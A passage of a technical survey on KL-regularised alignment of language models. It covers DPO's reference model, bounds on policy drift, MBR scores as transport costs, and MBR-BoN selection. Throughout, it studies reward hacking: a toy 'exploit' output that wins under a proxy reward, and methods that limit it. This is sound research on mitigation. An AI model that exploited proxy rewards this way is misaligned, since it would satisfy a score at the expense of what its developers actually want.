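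Fan describes another method with the same target, π*. It samples outputs from π0, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the network to imitate the weighted sample. This minimises KL(π*‖π), with the arguments in the opposite order from penalised training. Both methods have the same optimum if the network can represent π* exactly, but otherwise their optima may differ.

The Bayesian reading doesn't show that the target is good. Real Bayesian updating uses the probability of observed data, and a reward model's score is not usually the logarithm of such a probability. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood for this reason. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings, which include β. They also argue that penalised training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, since reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while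 methods that match a target without reinforcement learning work well. That is evidence for having a target distribution, but the reward still determines what the target is.

A further difficulty with the MBR score is that, if the evidence distribution is π0, the scores come from the same distribution as the prior, so the "update" contains no observation from outside the model. With exact-match utility, s(y) = π0(y), and the posterior favours whatever the prior already favoured. The update sharpens the model's distribution, and decision theory or experiments have to justify doing so.

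### The reference model in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on pairs of outputs without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from a common assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. If y_w and y_l have rewards r(y_w) and r(y_l), a person prefers y_w with probability

σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

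The rearranged formula for π* expresses each reward as β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. The term β log Z is the same for both outputs, so it disappears from the difference. That removes the one quantity that nobody can compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues then replace π* with the policy they are training and minimise

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π0(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π0(y_l)))

averaged over the data, where y_w is the output that people preferred. The reference policy enters through the two ratios. The quantity β log(π(y)/π0(y)) acts as an implicit reward, which is zero for every output when training starts from π = π0. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. A version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

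The reference should be the model that produced the preference pairs. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred outputs alone.

A small penalty weight β can let the model move far from the reference model. If people prefer one output to another 75% of the time, the outputs' rewards differ by log 3 ≈ 1.10 under the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred output over the other by 3^10, or about 59,000.

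*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. This constraint is looser than an explicit penalty because the loss compares probabilities only for outputs in the data. If each pair appears once with one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, whatever the value of β. In that case, the length of training and the need to fit every pair with one network limit how far the policy moves.

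Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward consistent with such preferences equals β log(π/π0) for some policy π, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Conversely, any policy that can produce the same outputs as π0 is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward. We therefore cannot infer how far a model has moved from π0 just because it is the KL-regularised optimum, unless we also fix the reward's range.

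### Bounds on drift from the penalty weight

Let R be the range of the reward, its highest value minus its lowest. The log-ratio between the optimum and the reference is

log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z

Z is an average of exp(r/β), so log Z lies between the lowest and highest values of r/β. The log-ratio log(π*/π0) = r/β − log Z therefore lies between −R/β and R/β for every output. KL(π*‖π0) is the average of this log-ratio over π*, so it is at most R/β.

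A second bound on the KL divergence is tighter when β is large. Since π0(y) = Z π*(y) exp(−r(y)/β) and the reference probabilities sum to 1, −log Z equals log E_{π*}[exp(−r/β)]. This gives

KL(π*‖π0) = E_{π*}[r/β] + log E_{π*}[exp(−r/β)]

A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, limits the logarithm of an average exponential. For any quantity ψ whose range is S, log E[exp(ψ)] ≤ E[ψ] + S²/8. Setting ψ = −r/β makes the two averages of r/β cancel and leaves

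KL(π*‖π0) ≤ R²/(8β²)

*Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) uses the same steps to bound the divergence between two exponentially reweighted distributions. The bound R²/(8β²) is smaller than R/β whenever R/β is below 8.

In the example the scores run from 0.145 to 0.570, so R = 0.425.

| β | Largest log-ratio (absolute) | R/β | KL(π*‖π0) | R²/(8β²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
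| 1 | 0.36 | 0.425 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 0.158 | 2.26 |
| 0.01 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 0.627 | 226 |

The bound on individual log-ratios is nearly exact because C scores far below everything else, and π* cuts its probability by almost the maximum factor. The bounds on the KL divergence are much looser because it averages over outputs of π*, which rarely include C, and the other three outputs have similar scores. The KL divergence comes close to R²/(8β²) only if β is large and the reference probability is split equally between outputs with the highest reward and outputs with the lowest.

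KL(π*‖π0) also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on β. As β falls, the KL rises towards log(1/π0(y)), where y is the top-scoring output. For A1 this ceiling is 1.20 nats, which is the tightest of the three limits at β = 0.01. It is little help for long texts because it can be very high. If the top-scoring text has a reference probability of 10^−40, the ceiling is 92 nats.

The bounds depend on β only through R/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The MBR score has a practical advantage here, because a utility between 0 and 1 keeps the score in the same range and R at most 1, whatever the evidence distribution. At β = 0.1, this guarantees log-ratios within 10 nats before anyone scores an output. A learned reward model's output often has no natural limits, so developers would have to clip or rescale it to get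 a comparable guarantee.

Ten nats still allows the probability of an output to rise by a factor of about 22,000. A bound on drift also does not prevent harm by itself. If the example's proxy reward replaces the MBR score, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the exploit C a probability of 0.86, with a drift of 2.2 nats, well below the bound of 4.5.

Drift also limits how much reward a policy can gain. For any policy π and a reward of range R,

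E_π[r] − E_{π0}[r] ≤ R √(KL(π‖π0)/2)

At β = 0.1, the MBR optimum in the example gains 0.042, while the inequality allows up to 0.119. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a version of the inequality for rewards with no fixed range, provided that extreme values are rare enough. Korbak and colleagues cite an experiment in which reward rose roughly in line with √KL throughout training, and they say that the Bayesian view had yet to explain this. The inequality shows that reward cannot grow faster than √KL for long, but it does not explain why reward should grow that fast.

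### Bounds on drift from the number of samples

Best-of-N uses no KL penalty, but the number of samples limits how far it drifts from the reference policy. Researchers long treated the formula log N − (N−1)/N as its exact KL divergence from that policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved the equality and showed that the formula is an upper bound. The bound is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 3.86 nats for N = 128.

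A picture from their paper leads to a short proof. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per output, as long as the output's reference probability, and arrange the stretches in order of reward. Sampling from π0 is then the same as picking a point uniformly at random and returning the output whose stretch contains it. Best-of-N picks N points and keeps the largest, which has density N u^(N−1) at the point u. The KL divergence of this density from the uniform one is

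∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N

Going from a point to its output discards information, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence.

Beirami and colleagues give a simple case in which the formula does not hold as an equality. A model produces one of two outputs with equal probability, and one has the higher reward. Selection can at most return that output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. Similarly, in the running example, keeping the sample with the highest exact MBR score gives a divergence of 1.18 nats with 16 samples and 1.20 with 128.

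The formula is usually close for long texts. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. With N = 128 and δ equal to one in a million, that bound is about 0.03 nats. The formula can be badly wrong for short answers, such as the final numbers in arithmetic problems, because they often have high probabilities.

Unlike the bounds from β, this one doesn't involve the reward at all. Rescaling the rewards leaves best-of-N unchanged, and doubling N adds at most about 0.69 nats to log N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, connect the two kinds of limit. For the soft version of best-of-N, which picks among N samples with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), they prove

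KL ≤ log(N / (1 + (N−1) exp(−R/β)))

As β goes to zero, the right-hand side tends to log N, which is a slightly weaker bound than the one for ordinary best-of-N. As N grows, it tends to R/β. With 16 samples, β = 0.1 and the range of MBR scores in the example, the bound is 2.58 nats.

### What carries over to a trained network

The bounds for best-of-N apply to the procedure itself, while those for β apply to π*, which a trained network only approximates. Fan notes that common training algorithms optimise substitutes for the penalised objective and need not reach its exact optimum.

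Part of the guarantee survives without the optimum. Suppose that training has left the policy no worse than the reference policy by the penalised objective. Then

β KL(π‖π0) ≤ E_π[r] − E_{π0}[r] ≤ R

and the drift is at most R/β, however imperfect the training. Combining the first inequality with the square-root limit on reward gives another bound, R²/(2β²), which is four times the figure for the exact optimum. A developer who measures both terms of the objective can check whether the condition holds.

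The limit on individual log-ratios does not hold for a trained network, which can raise the probability of one output by far more than a factor of exp(R/β) and still have a good average over outputs. Developers also average the objective over many prompts, so small drifts on most prompts can offset a large drift on a few, and the objective doesn't cover prompts outside the training distribution. Some current recipes set β to zero, in which case none of these limits applies.

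The bounds also assume one reward for each complete output. An agent that collects a reward at every step can accumulate a much larger total, and R must then cover the whole sequence. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, and a process that may stop after any step. The reference policy chooses between them with equal probability. At β = 1, the optimal policy takes the rewarded action 73% of the time, but it is about 2,000 times more likely than the reference policy to take that action 20 times in a row. This ratio has no upper limit because the process can run for any number of steps. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the shortfall identity still holds in such settings if the divergence is taken over whole sequences of actions.

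The bounds measure distance from the penalty's reference policy. If a developer trains a model, makes the result the new reference and trains again, the bounds add up, so after k rounds the log-ratios to the original model can reach kR/β. With the same frozen scores in every round, three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β ≈ 0.033.

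## What kind of closeness the MBR score measures

Unlike KL divergence, the MBR score depends on what the outputs mean, and Jinnai and colleagues argue that this makes it a good penalty for keeping outputs near the reference policy. They prove that maximising the score of an output minimises a Wasserstein distance to the reference policy's samples. The proof is correct for a single output, which is what decoding returns, but it does not extend to training, where the policy produces many different outputs.

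### The transport cost of one output

Let δ_y be the policy that always outputs y, and let π̂0 be the distribution that gives each of N samples from the reference policy a weight of 1/N. A transport plan μ(z, y') between them has one row for each output z of δ_y and one column for each sample y'. The rows must add up to the probabilities of δ_y, so every row except the one for y adds up to zero. The entries can't be negative, so those rows contain only zeros. The columns must add up to the probabilities of π̂0, and only the row for y can supply them, so μ(y, y') = π̂0(y'). There is exactly one plan, and the cheapest plan is therefore that one:

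W(δ_y, π̂0) = Σ_{y'} π̂0(y') c(y, y') = (1/N) Σᵢ c(y, y'ᵢ)

With c = 1 − u, the right-hand side is 1 − s(y), where s(y) is the score estimated from the samples, so the output with the highest MBR score has the lowest transport cost. The same holds with exact probabilities in place of samples, so in the running example A1 has a transport cost of 1 − 0.570 = 0.430.

Jinnai and colleagues set the cost to −u instead, which makes the "distance" from a distribution to itself −1 when every output has utility 1 with itself. This doesn't change which output is chosen, because every plan moves a total probability of 1, so adding a constant to the cost adds the same constant to every plan's total. A follow-up, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), uses a cost that is never negative, 1 minus the cosine similarity of two text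 embeddings.

The proof assumes nothing about the cost, so the result holds even where "Wasserstein distance" is a loose name. Strictly, the term requires a cost that is a metric, or a power of one. A metric is symmetric, is zero only between identical items, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. COMET is not symmetric. One minus cosine similarity gives zero for two different texts with the same embedding, and it also breaks the triangle inequality. If three embeddings point at 0°, 45° and 90°, each 45° step costs 0.29, but the direct move from 0° to 90° costs 1.00. Two rounds of fine-tuning could therefore each look small but leave a model much further from the original than the two costs suggest. For embeddings of length 1, the square root of the cosine cost is proportional to ordinary straight-line distance, so it obeys the triangle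 inequality.

### One output under each penalty

For a policy that always outputs y, the KL divergence from the reference is −log π0(y). The two penalties rank the outputs in the example differently.

| Output | Reference probability | KL penalty, −log π0(y) | MBR penalty, 1 − s(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.430 |
| A2 (paraphrase of A1) | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.435 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.540 |
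| C (exploit) | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.855 |

If a program picks the output with the highest reward minus β times the penalty, a large enough β makes its choice depend only on the penalty. With the KL penalty, it then picks the most probable output, B, which is MAP decoding. With the MBR penalty, it picks the central output, A1, which is MBR decoding.

Jinnai and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentences "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." KL divergence takes no account of their similarity, so a policy that always writes one is infinitely far from a policy that always writes the other, while the transport cost between the two policies is close to zero. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about single words. In its example, a reference policy describing a picture of a small cat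 favours "cat". A policy that favours "kitten" should count as closer to it than one that favours "table", but the KL divergence goes to infinity for both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, gives both the same value.

Splitting an answer into more wordings can raise its KL penalty much more than its MBR penalty. Suppose the reference policy spreads A1's probability of 0.30 over ten near-identical wordings at 0.03 each, with a utility of 0.9 between any two of them and between each of them and A2. The KL penalty for any one wording rises to 3.51, more than the penalty for the exploit C, while the MBR penalty rises only from 0.430 to 0.457. The KL penalty rises because a decoding program has to commit to one wording. This matters less in training, because a policy can keep all ten wordings in their original proportions, which leaves its KL divergence at 1.20.

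Jinnai and colleagues also object that samples alone give poor estimates of a large KL divergence. For one question about Broadway actors, they report values from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute −log π0(y) exactly for a given response, so the estimation problem arises mainly for models that return only text. The spread is a harder problem, because a penalty that varies by thousands will outweigh most rewards unless β is tiny. When Ichihara and colleagues tuned β for this penalty, the best value was the smallest they tried, 0.0001, in all fifteen combinations of dataset and reward model. That result could also mean that the penalty did not help at any weight.

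To test whether the MBR score tracks closeness in practice, Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses from a Mistral model for each of 1,000 instructions. They embedded the responses, reduced the embeddings to a few principal components (the directions in which they vary most), and measured each response's distance from the centre. This distance had an average correlation with the MBR score of −0.57 with two components and −0.85 with ten. Its average correlation with log-probability was only about 0.08 to 0.10.

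The strong correlation is close to a mathematical necessity. The utility was the cosine similarity of the same embeddings. If α(y) is an embedding of length 1 and m is the average embedding of the samples, then s(y) = α(y)·m and

|α(y) − m|² = 1 + |m|² − 2s(y)

In the full embedding space, a higher score is equivalent to a shorter distance to the average. The correlation between the two falls short of −1 partly because the experiment kept only some of the components. The weak correlation with log-probability is informative because it could have been strong. It shows that a response can be typical in meaning but improbable as a string.

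KL divergence can still be the better measure for some purposes, because it registers any change in the probabilities, including changes that a utility misses. If an embedding puts "take 5 mg" very near "take 50 mg", a policy can switch from one to the other at almost no transport cost, but KL divergence would treat the switch like any other.

### From one output to a whole policy

A policy in training has a spread of outputs, and the natural way to use the MBR score as a penalty is to average it over them. With the reference policy as frozen evidence, the average cost is

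1 − J(π) = Σ_y Σ_{y'} π(y) π0(y') c(y, y')

This is the cost of a particular transport plan, μ(y, y') = π(y) π0(y'), which pairs the outputs of the two policies at random. It is a valid plan but usually a wasteful one, since it moves probability between outputs even when the policies already agree. The cheapest plan can't cost more than this one, so

W(π, π0) ≤ 1 − J(π)

The two sides are equal when π always returns the same output, because only one plan is then possible. Otherwise the average cost measures how far a typical output of π is from the reference distribution, and a policy can match that distribution perfectly even though its typical output is some distance from it. The next table compares four policies in the example. The second replaces every A2 with its paraphrase A1 and changes nothing else. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in the last column is a distance between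 average embeddings, derived below.

| Policy | Average cost | Wasserstein distance | KL from π0 | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy, π0 | 0.497 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 merged into A1 | 0.495 | 0.025 | 0.333 | 0.013 |
| Always A1 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 1.204 | 0.364 |
| Always B | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.916 | 0.584 |

A policy that has lost three of its four outputs is closer to π0 by average cost than π0 is to itself. The reference policy's cost of 0.497 is the average dissimilarity between two of its samples, and a policy can lower its cost by producing less varied outputs. Using the average MBR score as a training penalty therefore pulls the policy towards the centre of the reference distribution and does not preserve the distribution. A larger β strengthens this contraction, whereas a larger β on a KL penalty brings the optimum back to π0.

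The same fault is well known in computational optimal transport. Exact transport plans are expensive to compute, so researchers often add a term that favours random pairing. In the form that Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, study, the cost between distributions a and b is

OT_ε(a, b) = min_μ { Σ μ(y, y') c(y, y') + ε KL(μ‖a⊗b) }

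where a⊗b is the plan that pairs outputs independently. At ε = 0 this is the ordinary transport cost. As ε grows, the plan has to approach independent pairing, and the cost approaches the average cost above. Feydy and colleagues point out that this limit is least when a is a single point, at the median of b if the cost is distance and at the mean if the cost is squared distance. For intermediate values of ε, fitting a to b still gives a shrunken copy of b. *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, a 2019 paper, calls this the entropic bias and notes that once ε is above zero, some other distribution costs less against b than b itself does. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the limit for large ε as a cross-energy, "not a distance".

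Contraction can still improve the outputs. In tests by Ichihara and colleagues on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, MBR decoding beat the best-of-N answer chosen by one of their reward models in 36.0% of cases, according to a stronger reward model. A random sample from the reference policy beat the same best-of-N answer in 20.5%. The central answer was better than the typical one, and someone who wants a single good answer may not mind losing the others. But contraction is a problem when a developer relies on the penalty to keep the model's behaviour as it was.

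### Penalising the true transport distance

One remedy is to penalise W(π, π0) itself. Ichihara and colleagues do this at decoding time, with a version of best-of-N that may return a probability distribution over the samples rather than a single one. The objective is E_π[R] − β W(π, π0), and its solution has a simple form. Maximising over π and minimising the transport cost can be done together, by choosing a plan μ that maximises

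Σ_{y,y'} μ(y, y') [R(y) − β c(y, y')]

Only the reference side of the transport plan is fixed, so the best policy can choose y separately for each reference output y'. It draws y' from π0 and replaces it with the y that maximises R(y) − β c(y, y'). An output changes only if the gain in reward exceeds β c(y, y').

With the proxy rewards of the example (0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0), turning A2 into A1 gives the largest gain relative to distance, 0.1 for a distance of 0.1. If β is above 1, no move gains enough to offset the transport penalty, and the policy stays at π0. The averaged MBR penalty with β = 2, by contrast, turns every output into A1. At β = 0.8 the transport penalty merges A2 into A1 and leaves B and C alone, which is roughly the desired result. But measuring the right distance doesn't correct the reward, and when β is below 0.67 the policy also turns B into the exploit C, because the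 gain of 0.6 then exceeds β times the distance of 0.9.

Ichihara and colleagues found that results with this penalty got worse as β increased, and that the best β was usually smaller than for the version that returns one output. They attribute this to the larger reward errors that a larger β guards against. The solution above suggests a simpler reason. With a heavy transport penalty, the method reverts to sampling from the reference policy, while with a heavy MBR penalty it becomes MBR decoding, which gives better answers than a random sample.

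### Correcting for self-similarity

The average MBR score can also be corrected directly if the utility is positive semidefinite, meaning it is an inner product of embeddings. The derivation below applies a standard identity for such functions to the MBR score. The derivation is only algebraic, so it is not evidence that the correction works in training.

Let m_π and m_0 be the average embeddings of outputs from π and π0. Averaging the utility over independent draws gives J(π) = m_π·m_0 for the average MBR score and S(π) = m_π·m_π for the policy's self-similarity, the average utility between two of its own samples. The squared distance between the average embeddings is

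|m_π − m_0|² = S(π) − 2J(π) + S(π0)

This quantity is the squared MMD. Rearranged, it gives

J(π) − ½S(π) = ½S(π0) − ½ MMD²(π, π0)

The reference policy's self-similarity is constant, so maximising the average MBR score minus half the policy's self-similarity is the same as minimising the MMD, which is zero when π = π0. In the example, this corrected score is 0.252 for the reference policy and 0.070 for a policy that always outputs A1, so the reference policy now correctly ranks higher.

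The factor of one half is essential. If a developer subtracted the whole of S(π), then starting from π0 the objective would rise fastest when probability moved to the output with the lowest MBR score, which is C. The same factor appears in the Sinkhorn divergence that Feydy and colleagues analyse, which corrects entropic transport in the same way:

S_ε(a, b) = OT_ε(a, b) − ½OT_ε(a, a) − ½OT_ε(b, b)

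As ε grows, this tends to half the squared MMD, in agreement with the derivation.

For training, the corrected objective amounts to a reward that changes with the policy. The objective's derivative with respect to π(y) is s_0(y) − s_π(y), where s_0 is the MBR score against reference samples and s_π is the MBR score against fresh samples from the policy. The reward is therefore highest for outputs that resemble the reference model's samples more than the policy's own. For a policy that has collapsed onto A1, it is −0.43 for A1 and 0.36 for B, so training would start by restoring B. When π = π0, the reward is zero for every output. Reinforcement learning algorithms often sample several outputs per prompt, and comparing each output with the others for the same prompt gives an estimate of s_π.

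A zero MMD guarantees only that the average embeddings match. In the example, no other policy has the same average as π0, but with cosine similarity on real texts, different policies can share an average. Any average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them, so with 768-dimensional embeddings a policy could match π0's average exactly using at most 769 texts. A zero MMD therefore permits a large loss of variety, though in most cases it rules out collapse onto one answer. Feydy and colleagues note that the MMD can distinguish all distributions if the similarity function is universal. A Gaussian function of embedding distance meets this technical condition, but cosine similarity does not. They also prove that the Sinkhorn divergence at any finite ε is zero only when the distributions match, for costs that include squared embedding distance. This result covers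 one minus cosine similarity, which is half the squared distance between embeddings of length 1. Neither the Gaussian MMD nor the Sinkhorn divergence can distinguish texts that share an embedding.

The MMD takes less computation than transport distances and needs fewer samples for a given accuracy. Feydy and colleagues warn that its gradients can nearly vanish for points at the edge of a distribution, so it may be slow to correct outlying outputs. Researchers have used it to train generative models, but that doesn't show how it would behave as a penalty on a language model.

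### A transport penalty in fine-tuning

Na and colleagues added a transport penalty to the training of language models. It compares the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a text, and weights any probability moved from one token to another by the distance between the tokens' embeddings in the reference model. An iterative procedure, the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, finds the transport plan and produces a value for each token, which the training algorithm subtracts from the reward as it would a KL term. They kept only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and each distribution's 128 most probable tokens, which limited the extra training time per step to 2.5%.

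They also smooth the transport problem, but their smoothing term is the entropy of the plan, not its divergence from independent pairing, so the contraction that Feydy and colleagues describe doesn't apply. For a fixed reference distribution, the policy that minimises this penalty is a slightly blurred copy of the reference, in which some of each token's probability spreads to its neighbours. This biases the policy towards more variety, but the effect should be small at the setting they used unless the token embeddings lie very close together.

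With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4 preferred the transport-penalised model's outputs to the KL-penalised model's in 61% of comparisons on summarisation and 62% on dialogue. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the summarisation figure was only 53%. On a set of programming problems, the transport-penalised model solved 8.79% at the first attempt, against 8.32% with the KL penalty and 7.84% before reinforcement learning. Each win rate comes from five random draws of 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, the transport penalty scored 4.27 and KL 4.00, but another divergence that ignores meaning scored 4.26.

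During training, the transport and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92, so they mostly measured the same changes in the policy. One reason may be that the transport penalty compares tokens. It can reflect that "kitten" is close to "cat", but not that two sentences with different structures make the same claim. Working on tokens makes no difference for KL divergence, because the token-level divergences, averaged over the policy's own outputs, add up to the divergence between whole texts. Transport distances don't add up in this way, and the sum of token distances can be large for two policies that express the same thing in a different order.

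## Combining a learned reward with the MBR score

MBR decoding makes no use of a learned reward, and best-of-N uses nothing else. Jinnai and colleagues combine the two in a method they call MBR-BoN. It draws N samples from the reference policy and returns the one that maximises

R(y) + β s(y)

where R is the proxy reward and s is the MBR score against the same N samples. With β = 0 this is best-of-N. As β grows the reward matters less, and the choice approaches that of MBR decoding.

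In the running example, the exploit C has a total of 1.0 + 0.145β and A1 has 0.6 + 0.570β, so A1 overtakes C once β exceeds 0.4/0.425 ≈ 0.94. Below that value, MBR-BoN returns C whenever the sample contains it, just as best-of-N does. If the sample contains only B and C, B wins only when β exceeds about 1.9.

With β = 2 and exact MBR scores, C ranks last, and the expected true reward is 0.530 for two samples and 0.600 for sixteen, compared with 0.483 and 0.264 for best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which harder optimisation no longer raises the true reward. In the example, best-of-N reaches this threshold at N = 2, while MBR-BoN with β = 2 never does. But MBR-BoN helps only if unusual outputs with high proxy rewards tend to be bad.

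### Tests on instructions and dialogue

Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN on AlpacaFarm and on two parts of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. They sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from two small models, Mistral and Dolly, and used the cosine similarity of text embeddings as the utility. They used three public reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST, as proxies, and a more accurate one, Eurus, as the "gold" reward that stood in for the true reward. On AlpacaFarm, the three proxies' rank correlations with Eurus were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the responses.

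For each proxy and dataset, β was set to whichever of the tested values, from 0.000001 to 20, gave the highest Eurus score on 1,000 development prompts.

| Dataset | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The tuned values of β differ by a factor of up to 400. Some of this probably reflects the scales of the rewards, because a reward with a wider range needs a larger β to balance it. But scale cannot explain why the best β for SHP-Large was 0.05 on one half of hh-rlhf and 2 on the other. The proxy's quality may explain this difference, since Ichihara and colleagues report that SHP-Large's rank correlation with Eurus was 0.38 on helpfulness and only 0.09 on harmlessness. For OASST, the best value was always the largest one tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

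In a later analysis, ten development prompts were enough to tune β close to its best value and beat best-of-N. The responses to those prompts still need gold scores, but no model needs retraining. The extra computation is also small. On one GPU, generating 128 responses took 134 seconds and comparing them took 2 seconds.

On the test prompts, MBR-BoN had a higher Eurus score than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings. Its proxy reward was lower than that of best-of-N, which always picks the sample with the highest proxy reward from the same set. The advantage disappeared when the proxy was good. With SHP-Large as the proxy and SHP-XL as the gold reward, which had a rank correlation of 0.66, the best β was close to zero and MBR-BoN gained almost nothing. In another test, the proxies were reward models trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 AlpacaFarm preferences. MBR-BoN helped most with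 many samples and a poor proxy, and it only matched best-of-N when the proxy was trained on 4,000 preferences.

Jinnai and colleagues repeated their test of the MBR score as a measure of closeness on other data. The correlation between the score and distance from the centre of the samples ranged from −0.57 to −0.85 on AlpacaFarm and was almost the same on hh-rlhf. It was weaker, from −0.39 to −0.67, for German-English translation with COMET as the utility. The translation result may be the better evidence, because the correlation is not mathematically guaranteed with COMET.

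They also used MBR-BoN to choose training data. For each instruction, they sampled 128 responses from Mistral. The preferred response in each pair was the one selected by either MBR-BoN or best-of-N, and the rejected response was always the one with the lowest OASST reward. They trained Mistral on these pairs with DPO. Over three runs, the models trained on MBR-BoN's selections had higher Eurus scores than those trained on best-of-N's, and both scored well above models trained on pairs of random samples.

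Eurus is itself a reward model, so these results show that adding the MBR score to one learned reward makes it agree better with another. An error that Eurus shares with the MBR term would count as an improvement. To check the results for the DPO models, Jinnai and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 300 prompts per dataset, and its grades ranked the models in the same order. GPT-4o agreed with Eurus about 71% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 75% on hh-rlhf. Jinnai and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be desirable.

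### Log-probability as the penalty

Replacing the MBR score with the KL divergence of a single output gives a rule that maximises R(y) + β log π0(y). The rule works well in the running example. A1 overtakes C once β exceeds 0.22, because the exploit is improbable as a string as well as unusual in meaning. B takes the lead only when β exceeds 0.70.

On real responses, Jinnai and colleagues found that this rule barely improved on best-of-N. Ichihara and colleagues tested it with five proxies on the same three datasets, and it never won more than 50% of comparisons with best-of-N. With SHP-XL on the helpfulness prompts, it won only 13.9%. Even the smallest β available, 0.0001, may have been too large. The log-probabilities of the responses to the Broadway question had a standard deviation of 1,039, so this β changes a typical response's total by about 0.1, which is a lot for a reward that runs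 from 0 to 1.

The penalty mostly measured length, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. Ichihara and colleagues found correlations between length and probability of −0.85 to −0.92, so a penalty on improbable strings favours short responses. The Eurus reward did not show this bias. Its correlation with the reference policy's probability was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, 0.09 on harmlessness and −0.10 on helpfulness.

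The log-probability rule also differs from the KL-penalised optimum. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, show what happens when log π0(y) is part of the reward and the KL penalty remains in place. If c is the weight on log π0(y), the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π0(y)^α exp(r(y)/β), with α = 1 + c/β

An exponent above 1 acts like a lower sampling temperature, concentrating the policy on its most probable texts. Best-of-N candidates already come from π0, so a rule that adds their log-probability favours probable texts a second time. The rule therefore sharpens the reference policy instead of keeping the output close to it.

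Ichihara and colleagues also tried a version that can return a probability distribution over the samples, as the training objective allows. It did worse than a random sample in 10 of 15 settings. The results are hard to reconcile with the stated formula. At the smallest β, nearly all the probability should go to the response that the single-output rule picks, so the two versions should score about the same. But with OASST on AlpacaFarm, the single-output rule won 47.7% of comparisons with best-of-N, and the tuned distribution won 12.6%. The code may have computed something other than the formula, so these results are weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

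### A rule that favours longer responses

Ichihara and colleagues then tested a much simpler rule, which chooses the sample that maximises

R(y) − β/|y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. The deduction is larger for short responses, so the rule favours long ones. It uses neither the reference policy's probabilities nor any similarity between responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against best-of-N with 128 samples from Mistral, according to Eurus. The first figure in each cell is for MBR-BoN and the second is for the length rule.

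| Dataset | OASST | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | PairRM | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 50.6 / 52.0 | 50.2 / 50.3 | 49.0 / 50.2 | 50.7 / 50.1 | 49.9 / 50.8 |
| Harmlessness | 52.1 / 52.2 | 62.2 / 54.8 | 57.1 / 54.2 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 49.9 / 51.6 |
| Helpfulness | 52.5 / 52.7 | 52.4 / 49.9 | 50.1 / 50.8 | 50.1 / 50.0 | 49.9 / 50.2 |

The length rule was ahead of MBR-BoN in nine settings, behind in five and level in one. Most of the differences are tiny. With about 1,000 prompts per dataset, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 to 1.8 points, and ties make it smaller. MBR-BoN has the higher average, 51.8% against 51.3%, entirely because of the two harmlessness settings with SHP rewards. Without them, MBR-BoN averages 50.6% and the length rule 50.8%.

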